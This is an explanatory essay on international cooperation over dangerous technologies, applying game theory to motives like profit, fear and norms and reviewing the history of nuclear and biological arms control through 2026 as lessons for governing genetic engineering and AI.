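# Can global rules for genetic engineering, self-driving vehicles and AI work without profit or fear?

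## What the question asks and why countries find it hard to cooperate

No country can fully regulate genetic engineering, self-driving vehicles or artificial intelligence (AI) on its own. Organisms with altered DNA can spread across borders, car makers sell the same driving software in many markets, and people on one continent use AI models that companies on another have built. Governments therefore have reason to want common rules. But they also have reason to leave the effort to others, or to sign and then cheat, because restraint means giving something up and no world government exists to punish countries that refuse it. Agreements on dangerous technologies exist nonetheless. The question is how far such an agreement can rest on anything other than commercial gain or fear.

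### Who has called for global rules

In *The age of disorder*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) imagined the United States forbidding the genetic engineering of human embryos. The ban would not stop scientists in North Korea, and if their work gave North Korea some economic or military advantage, the United States would be tempted to break its own ban. In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, a speech to the World Economic Forum, Harari (2020) described how a race can start even when no government wants killer robots or engineered babies, because each reasons that "we can't trust our rivals not to do it" and so goes first.

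Harari's model for the alternative was the football World Cup, where France cannot play Croatia unless both accept the same rules. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a country that rejects a rule against engineering embryos can still engineer them, while a team that rejects the rules of football doesn't get a match. Harari granted that regulating technology would be much harder than regulating football, and much of what follows explains why.

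Much earlier, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons because their products may be able to copy themselves and because small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of development and even the pursuit of certain knowledge. The United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries encouraged him, but he saw that the newer technologies would be harder to give up. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies develop the newer technologies for sale, so verification (checking, by inspection or measurement, that parties do what they promised) would repeatedly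 conflict with trade secrets.

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, agreed with Joy about the dangers but rejected his solution. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) argued that states would never carry out a general ban, because the same techniques cure diseases and because defenders need to study whatever a cheater might build. He wanted transnational agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and to trigger sanctions, from economic penalties up to military force. States and firms would have to admit the inspectors, and Hughes counted their refusal to do so among the main obstacles. His answer was a popular movement strong enough to make them comply, so even a proposal this coercive ultimately depends on people caring.

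In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, the technology writer Jamie Metzl treated AI and engineered biology as symptoms of one collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each gains more by leaving the effort to others. National rules on genome editing, modified crops and risky virus research are strict in some countries and absent in others. Metzl wanted every country to have workable rules of its own, rather than a single code for all, and a national coordinator for shared global problems. A body linked to the United Nations would coordinate the work of these national coordinators. He also pointed out that governments have denied the World Health Organization the mandate and money it needs, even after a pandemic, which is an awkward precedent for the body he proposed.

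### Two kinds of profit, two kinds of fear, and the other motives

Profit can give countries and companies a reason to adopt a common rule or a reason to break it. A car maker gains from a common rule if it can sell one design everywhere instead of redesigning it for each market. This is profit as a driver, the commercial or economic gain that a country or company expects from having the rule. But a laboratory can also profit by breaking a rule and selling a treatment its competitors have agreed not to offer. This kind of profit rewards free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint or effort without contributing.

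There are also two kinds of fear. Fear of harm, meaning damage from the technology itself, usually gives governments a reason to agree. Fear of rivals is the fear of losing wealth or security if others advance while one holds back. Harari's story about North Korea is entirely about fear of rivals. This fear does not always work against agreement, since two competitors may both prefer to stop rather than risk losing the race, but it makes every promise harder to believe.

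The remaining candidates include norms and reciprocity. A norm is a shared standard of right conduct that people follow without being paid or threatened. Some norms are moral standards shared by a whole society, and others belong to a profession. Joy, for example, wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code modelled on the Hippocratic oath that included a duty to blow the whistle. Reciprocity means answering restraint with restraint and cheating with cheating.

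Humanitarian concern and scientific curiosity have both produced things of worldwide value. The economist Scott Barrett gave an example of each in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The March of Dimes, an American charity, is a non-profit institution, which means it may not distribute earnings to owners. It paid for research on both of the main polio vaccines, which health workers now use around the world. CERN, the European physics laboratory, came out of a 1953 treaty under which governments shared the cost of equipment that probably none of them would have bought alone. But curiosity can also do harm. Joy listed "our competitive need to know" among the forces driving the race he feared, and recalled that the physicists at Los Alamos kept working on the atomic bomb after the defeat of Germany, whose bomb they had feared.

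### Three games and four kinds of public good

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which of these motives matters where. Three games describe most cases.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Talking does not help much, because each side would like to break any promise it makes. In an assurance game, each side wants to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to do so. In the traditional example, a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, but a hunter who doubts that the other will help will hunt a hare instead, which one person can catch alone. Cooperation can fail through doubt alone, even though neither hunter wants to cheat a partner who cooperates.

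In a coordination game, all sides want a common rule and differ, if at all, only over which one. Barrett's example was which side of the road to drive on. Gibraltar switched to the right in 1929 and Sweden in 1967, both to fit in with their neighbours and avoid accidents, and no treaty had to compel them. Harari's World Cup is also a coordination game, but a ban on engineering embryos is not, at least as he described it.

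Barrett also sorted global public goods by the kind of effort they need. A global public good benefits every country, including those that pay nothing for it, and one country can enjoy it without leaving less for others. Some of these goods depend on the total effort of all countries. Cutting a tonne of greenhouse gas emissions does the same good wherever it happens, so each country is tempted to let others do the cutting. Other goods need only a single best effort. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's 2007 book of the same name, gives the example of a missile system to divert an asteroid. One capable country could build it and would have good reason to, even if the others contributed nothing.

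The supply of a weakest-link good depends on the country that does least. Smallpox eradication is the great success of this kind. As long as the virus survived anywhere, other countries had to keep vaccinating. By the estimates Barrett cited, eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world, including $150 million to the United States, while international assistance totalled roughly $98 million. The United States could have paid that entire sum and recovered it within a year. Yet voluntary contributions were, in Barrett's word, "miserly", and the campaign nearly failed. Even so large a return barely brought in the money, so there is little reason to expect the prospect of gain alone to produce an agreement.

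The fourth kind is mutual restraint, in which states provide the good by not doing something. Barrett discussed one example in the book, a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning. He also treated bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement this way, and Anomaly objected that this stretches the idea too far. Everyone can recognise the end of polio as a benefit, whatever their morals, but many people have no informed view on enhancement, and some would welcome it. The objection matters for any technology that people disagree about, because a country that sees no harm in the activity is not free-riding when it declines to join the ban.

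A single technology can pose several of these problems. The recipe for a new vaccine is a single-best-effort good, but Barrett classes defence against a deliberately released pathogen as a weakest-link good, because a release anywhere leaves every country exposed.

### Two countries choosing between restraint and racing

An example shows how the motives change the game. Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back on a dangerous technology or race ahead. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If one races alone, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. The numbers are invented, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

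A country gets more by racing than by holding back, whether the other country holds back (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Racing therefore dominates, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other country does. Both countries race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had held back.

Two separate incentives produce this result. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, defined "greed" as the extra payoff from exploiting a partner who cooperates, and "fear" as the extra loss from cooperating with a partner who does not. Both terms refer to differences between payoffs, not emotions. In the example, greed is 5 − 3 = 2 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. For global rules, greed is the profit from breaking a rule that others follow, and fear is the loss from following a rule that rivals break. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The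 strategy dynamics of collective systems*, classified games by whether each quantity is positive or negative. When both are positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When only fear is positive, it is an assurance game. When both are negative, each side does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The table gives one country's payoff in the original game and in five variations.

| Version | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Race alone | Both race | Greed | Fear | Result |
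|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Racing dominates |
| (a) Both lose 3 if anyone races | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | Mutual restraint and mutual racing both stable |
| (b) Both lose 3 for each racer | 3 | −3 | 2 | −5 | −1 | −2 | Restraint dominates |
| (c) As (b), but a lone restrainer loses 3 more | 3 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −1 | 1 | Mutual restraint and mutual racing both stable |
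| (d) Original, plus 3 for restraint | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 | −1 | −2 | Restraint dominates |
| (e) Original, with a weight of ¾ on the other's payoff | 5.25 | 3.75 | 5 | 1.75 | −0.25 | −2 | Restraint dominates |

Versions (a) and (b) add fear of harm. In (a) the damage comes in full as soon as either country races, as it might with an organism that escapes and spreads. Neither country wants to race first, because it would get 2 instead of 3. But if the other country has already raced, holding back prevents no damage and adds a competitive loss (−3 against −2). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone. Fear of harm has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. In (b) each country that races adds to the damage, so restraint prevents some harm even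 when the other country races, and it is the better choice whatever the other country does.

Barrett (2013) found that treaties can easily coordinate countries when they know for certain what level of activity triggers a catastrophe and when avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. When the net benefits are lower, treaties typically fail. Nobody can name the corresponding threshold for AI or for most uses of genetic engineering, so treaties may not coordinate countries as easily in those fields.

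Version (c) is the same as (b), except that fear of rivals returns. A country that holds back alone now loses a further 3 because it falls behind. Its payoff drops to −6, while racing would give it −5, so it races if it expects the other country to race. Fear of rivals therefore makes mutual racing stable again, even though the countries face the same physical danger as in (b) and understand it just as well.

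The outcome then depends on trust. In both (a) and (c), a country does better to hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above one half. If the loss from falling behind in (c) rises from 3 to 5, that chance must be above three quarters. This is why verification is useful in practice: inspectors can make a government more confident that it will not fall behind without noticing, though they cannot remove the danger of falling behind.

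Version (d) adds a reward of 3 for restraint to the original game. Any reward above 2 would work, because a country gains 2 by racing alone. The reward could be aid, access to a market or a share in the technology's benefits, and it is the simplest model of profit as a driver. However, somebody must fund the reward and check that the recipient has earned it, and if it stops, the countries return to the original game.

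Version (e) uses neither money nor danger. Each country counts the other's payoff as part of its own, at some weight *w*, which represents a norm. Against a country that holds back, restraint is now worth 3 + 3*w* and racing is worth 5, so restraint is better if *w* is above ⅔. Against a country that races, restraint is worth 5*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*, so restraint is better if *w* is above ¼. Restraint is therefore the better choice in both cases only if *w* is above ⅔. That is a lot to ask of a government, which must value three dollars of foreign gain at more than two dollars of its own. If *w* is between ¼ and ⅔, each country would hold back if the other raced but race if the other held back.

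A less demanding norm is to do one's part provided that others do theirs. *Earth stewardship*, an article on climate and other environmental problems, describes how such a preference turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem with several possible outcomes, some of them better for everyone. With the numbers above, this would happen if a government's dislike of racing against a cooperating country lowered its payoff from doing so by more than 2. Because the norm is conditional, mutual racing also remains stable, so countries again need assurance that others will do their part.

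### Three accounts of why states cooperate

Scholars of international relations disagree about which of these forces matters most. Realists such as John Mearsheimer start from the absence of any authority above states. Barrett (1999) is not a realist work, but it sets out the core of this argument formally: in a prisoner's dilemma, states with no authority above them may be unable to sustain the outcome that is best for all of them. Realists add that a government has to care about its position relative to others, because a rival's lead today can become a threat tomorrow. A government that cares only about the gap between itself and its rival will race even in version (b), since harm that falls equally on both sides leaves the gap unchanged. A government that also cares about its own gains may still race. In (b), racing against a country that holds back becomes the better choice once a government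 counts a rival's gain as a loss to itself worth more than one sixth of that gain.

On this view, powerful states use treaties to agree to what they already found convenient. They give up weapons they did not want and accept inspections that do not reach anything important. Hughes leaned toward a different view, but he supplied some evidence for this one when he noted that neither the United States nor Russia would agree to "anytime, anywhere" inspection of nuclear facilities in the arms reduction treaties of the early 1990s.

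Institutionalists, prominently Robert Keohane, accept that states are self-interested and that no authority stands above them, but argue that states can still cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that in repeated play, a player can use each move to reward or punish the other player's previous one. If a country in the original game races once and its rival then races in every later round, the country gains 2 now and loses 2 in each later round. If the chance of each further round is at least one half, cheating brings no net gain on average. Organisations help by making cheating visible, giving countries a regular place to bargain and attaching rewards and penalties to conduct. They aim for a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party finds it in its own interest to join and keep, with no higher authority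 to enforce it.

The arithmetic also shows that cooperation could break down if racing once brings a lead that nobody can ever close, because there are then no later rounds to worry about. The threat to answer cheating with cheating is believable between two countries, but Barrett argued that it weakens as more join, because countries that punish others also hurt themselves. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, other countries still made their own cuts, which was admirable but did little to deter staying out. Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, offered a more hopeful version of the institutional argument. Where the hard part is getting started, institutions can help early movers change the costs and benefits for those who follow, so that countries come to want what they once resisted.

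The third account, which the political scientist Martha Finnemore did much to develop, concerns where states' interests come from. Realists and institutionalists mostly take those interests as given and ask how states will pursue them. Norm-based scholars argue that governments learn what a respectable state does from other governments, from scientists and campaigners, and from their own citizens, and that they stop considering some options without ever weighing the consequences. If that is right, the payoffs in the table are themselves a product of persuasion, and the most lasting agreement is one that no government is tempted to break.

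Harari's example, which may be the best known, is that France and Germany can no longer imagine fighting each other, after centuries in which another war was always plausible. But in his 2017 essay he gave much of the credit for the wider peace to the atomic bomb, and he praised the European Union for building a mechanism that keeps the continent in harmony. Because fear and institutions were present throughout, we can't tell from this case whether the norm against war would have grown without them. Harari also acknowledged that people differ widely over using bioengineering and AI to upgrade human beings, so for some of these technologies a norm would first have to be created.

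Official statements will not settle the dispute, because a government acting from interest has every reason to claim it is acting on principle. Its conduct is better evidence, particularly when a patent expires, a danger recedes, a subsidy ends or a rival pulls ahead. Assessing an agreement therefore means finding out what started it, what motive sustains it now, and whether it would survive if that motive vanished.

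## Nuclear and biological weapons

Fear should be most effective at producing global rules for nuclear and biological weapons, because an atomic bomb can destroy a city in seconds and a released pathogen can start an epidemic. The atomic bombings of August 1945 made the first danger obvious. The wartime allies tried to agree on international control of atomic weapons in 1946 and failed, although conditions were unusually good: only one country had atomic bombs, and the allies were still talking to each other. The agreements that governments later reached covered less and often offered members something besides safety.

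### The Baruch Plan

Scientists pressed for international control of the bomb before most politicians knew about it. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks before an arms race began. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how scientists from the project campaigned for international control after the war. One of them, J. Robert Oppenheimer, led the group of experts that wrote the most detailed American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946.

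The report assumed that inspection alone would fail. It proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant with a military use, while countries kept their power stations and peaceful research. Any such plant outside the authority's control would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no single country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

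President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch made it tougher, and also friendlier to business by leaving mining and refining to private companies under the authority's supervision. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) warned that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb" and demanded swift and certain punishment for violators. He argued that no great power could be allowed to veto that punishment, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how, but only once the control system was working and governments had set the penalties.

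Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Either order left one side exposed partway through. The American plan began with a survey of raw materials, which would have revealed Soviet uranium supplies to the Americans while they still had all their bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it had to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone had a tested way of checking that nobody else was building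 one. Unlike players in the simple games described earlier, who choose at the same moment, the two governments would have acted in turn, and whoever moved first took the larger risk. Even two governments that sincerely wanted a world without atomic weapons could therefore have rejected each other's plan.

Inspection raised a similar difficulty, because inspectors who can find a hidden weapons programme will also see much else that a rival would like to know. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without Soviet leaders seeing it as a threat to their existence.

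Both governments also had little desire for the deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from his files that show him and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, managing the talks closely. In October 1946 a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then added inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up a bomb of his own. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an ox cart.

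In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Fear of harm in 1946 helps explain how such a radical plan became official American policy, but it did not decide the outcome. In Zaidi and Dafoe's interpretation, Stalin was not much afraid of the bomb or of an arms race, and most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead. Both governments worried far more about being weaker than the other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that applies this history to AI, including proposals to revive the international authority. It repeats the warning that rivals will not accept a plan that locks in one country's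 lead.

### Atoms for Peace

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for an international agency that would spread the civil benefits of nuclear technology. He hoped it would also slow the arms race. Fischer writes in *Looking back*, an essay for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, that the proposal's chief purpose was to reduce American and Soviet stocks of nuclear material until neither country had enough for a knock-out first strike. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957, none of Eisenhower's main aims was likely to be achieved soon.

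The agency came into being anyway, because it had something to offer. Twelve countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and India, presented a draft statute, and 81 countries approved it unanimously in October 1956. According to the IAEA, the statute requires it to promote nuclear energy for "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes.

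Soviet leaders joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because they expected political influence and scientific exchange, and did not want the United States to dominate civil nuclear energy, according to *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fear of the bomb had little to do with their decision. The Soviet Union sided with India and other developing countries against safeguards, the checks meant to keep civil material out of weapons. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* notes that those countries worried safeguards would divide the world into atomic "haves" and "have-nots". They wanted reactors and isotopes, and had to accept inspections to get them.

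### Cuba and the test ban

The world came closest to nuclear war in October 1962, when American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded the missiles' removal. After thirteen days Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them, in exchange for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. That August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

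The timing is good evidence that fear mattered, but the negotiations had begun in 1958, well before the crisis. The three powers had also observed an informal moratorium on testing for almost three years, until the Soviet Union ended it in 1961. Underground tests were the obstacle because instruments of the day could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. After the crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three visits a year and Kennedy's negotiators lowered their demand to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

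Governments also feared the slower harm of fallout from nuclear tests. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific showered Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. A citizens' committee in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth in 1958 and found that radioactive strontium from tests was building up in them. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered the signatures of thousands of scientists against testing. Each open-air test added to the dose, so a country that stopped did some good even if others carried on, and this made agreement easier.

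The gaps in the Partial Test Ban Treaty suggest that states acted out of self-interest. The superpowers had already learned a great deal from open-air tests and could learn more underground, where both continued testing for decades. France and China had more to lose and refused to sign. Yet France moved its tests underground after 1974, following protests in the Pacific and legal action by Australia and New Zealand at the International Court of Justice. China carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980. Both countries came to follow a rule they had never accepted, which looks like the influence of a norm, though the option of testing underground made the rule far easier to follow.

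### The bargain of 1968

Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, was the main attempt to prevent this. It defined nuclear-weapon states as those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised never to acquire the weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on their civil nuclear material.

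States that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty got two promises in return. The treaty affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits those able to help to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five recognised nuclear powers also undertook to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

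So gain was part of the bargain from the start. It was a weaker incentive than it looks, because for more than two decades countries that had not joined could get the same reward. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India took the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, from that reactor. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they did not make inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear activities a general condition of sale until 1992. In 2008 they loosened that rule by exempting India, at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner and a customer.

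Protection probably mattered more to the countries best able to build a bomb. American nuclear weapons protected West Germany and Japan, and when South Korea and Taiwan began working towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s, American pressure stopped them. The two superpowers also shared an interest in limiting the number of nuclear-armed countries and in keeping West Germany from becoming one. They submitted matching drafts of the treaty in 1967, while they were on opposite sides of the war in Vietnam.

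Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but most members never had the means or the wish to build a bomb, so the high membership is weak evidence that the treaty works. The more informative cases are India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined and each faced enemies it thought might destroy it or take its territory. A receding threat also helps explain why South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The war in Angola, where its army had fought, was winding down, isolation had become expensive, and its government was preparing to end apartheid.

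### How safeguards work, and where they failed

Safeguards work like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material and where it is kept. The agency compares those figures with each plant's records and with the sales other countries report. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and sample the material, and between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show tampering. If the numbers do not match, the agency asks for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the agency's board of 35 countries can find the government in breach and report it to the Security Council.

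This procedure makes cheating slower and more likely to be detected, which gives other countries time to act, but it doesn't physically prevent a country from building a bomb. Whether others act depends on the Security Council, where the five permanent members still hold the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

Iraq exposed the largest gap in the system: inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared. They had regularly visited its declared sites and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a complex they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency introduced an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information, short-notice access and the right to take environmental samples beyond declared sites. Most members have accepted it, but it remains voluntary.

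Inspectors' samples in 1992 contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced, but the response did not stop the country from building a bomb. North Korea refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its reactors from 1994 until it collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests, so a country can use its membership to gain nuclear skills and then leave.

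An exiled opposition group, not inspectors, revealed Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran has always said that its programme is civil and that it has a treaty right to one. A 2015 agreement with six powers brought strict limits and unusually close inspection, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran then began exceeding the limits. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and within days Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. The strikes gave other governments a reason to hesitate before letting inspectors map their plants.

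### The nuclear agreements in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, those ready for use on long-range missiles and at bomber bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia had offered to keep to the central limits for another year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that the offer did not include verification. The United States never formally replied.

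*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) describes each side's position. American officials objected that the treaty left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and did nothing about the growth of China's arsenal. China refused to join talks until the two larger powers had made cuts. Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This reciprocal arrangement had very little to support it, because Russia had stopped the treaty's data exchanges in 2023 and the United States had then withheld its own data. The case also shows how a third country can upset a bargain between two, because the limits looked less attractive to the United States once it expected to have a second serious nuclear rival.

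The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert. Russia and the United States held about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China had around 620 and was adding to them faster than any other country. Kristensen and Korda explain in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that the world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. Military stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year, although part of the change reflects a new assessment of Russian forces.

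Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reported that four weeks of talks in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded sites. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argued that a single regional dispute had blocked agreement, as also happened in 2015 and 2022, and that these conferences should not focus on such disputes.

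The treaty's obligations still apply when a conference ends without a final document. SIPRI reports that Germany and several other European allies of the United States have shown interest in arrangements with France and Britain to supplement American nuclear protection. If that protection is what persuaded capable countries not to build nuclear weapons, doubts about it may threaten the treaty more than the lack of a final document does.

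### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. The decision later encouraged Bill Joy. Nixon presented it partly as a matter of principle, but the reasons his government discussed were mostly practical. Germs act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own side. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had little to gain from perfecting a weapon that poorer countries might then copy cheaply.

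Public anger mattered too. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve-gas trial, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism around the world. Giving up germ weapons answered some of that anger while allowing the United States to keep using those chemicals in Vietnam. The biologist Matthew Meselson of Harvard, who had known Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger there, gave the White House arguments for renouncing germ weapons.

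Britain had already proposed separating biological weapons from the harder problem of chemical ones, and the talks moved quickly after Nixon's announcement. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents except for peaceful purposes, such as vaccines and protective research. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter with that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The United States and its allies accepted a treaty without inspections because they placed little military value on biological weapons, and so thought they had little to lose if others cheated.

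The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official copies of the convention, violated it with a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that worked on weapons under the cover of civil biotechnology. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

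Former insiders have said that Soviet officials did not believe the American renunciation and assumed that a secret programme continued. They therefore thought they were in a prisoner's dilemma, although the United States had already stopped its programme. Soviet inspectors in American laboratories might have reduced this suspicion, and foreign inspectors in Soviet laboratories would have made the large Soviet programme much harder to hide.

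From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to add such checks. It would have required countries to declare their most relevant laboratories and plants, accept visits to them, and submit to investigations if another member raised a serious suspicion. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and further work on it. American officials argued that the visits would rarely catch a cheater, since a plant can switch between vaccines and weapons and a small laboratory is easy to clean. They also said the visits would expose biodefence work and companies' secrets. The American drug industry had pressed the second point hard, so Joy's prediction that verification would conflict with trade secrets came true about a year after he made it.

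The technical objection is serious, because no inspector can prove that a fermenter has only ever held vaccine. But the Soviet case suggests that imperfect inspections can still be useful. Governments had also accepted comparably intrusive inspections for chemicals. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit commercial plants, and much of the chemical industry helped design the system. European allies of the United States were willing to accept the biological protocol despite its weaknesses. Some other governments also had objections, but the American refusal meant they did not have to defend them.

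Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to re-examine compliance and verification. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. In a message to the working group's meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded members that the convention still had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Guterres credited the convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years. It may have helped, but one of its founders was preparing for germ warfare for roughly the first seventeen of those years, so the treaty alone cannot explain why no catastrophe occurred.

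### What the Pugwash conferences contributed

The Pugwash conferences are the best-known attempt by a non-profit institution to influence these agreements. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein and began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, with money from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Their organiser, Joseph Rotblat, had left the atomic bomb project in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not going to build a bomb. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended as private individuals, without publicity. The meetings were valuable because many of these scientists advised their governments.

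The best-documented example concerns the test ban. At a private Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic earthquake detectors on each other's territory, so that fewer inspectors would have to visit. A few months later, in December, Khrushchev included such stations in his offer to Kennedy. However, the stations were meant to detect underground tests, which the 1963 treaty did not cover. Pugwash influenced the negotiation, but there is much less reason to think that it produced the treaty.

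At Pugwash and related meetings before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, American scientists argued that such defences would only provoke the other side into building more missiles. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still thought it absurd to limit a purely defensive weapon, but his government signed the treaty five years later. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has used Soviet sources to argue that these contacts helped to change minds in Moscow. But Soviet leaders had another reason to sign, because the United States had begun to build its own defence and they could expect to lose a race in that technology.

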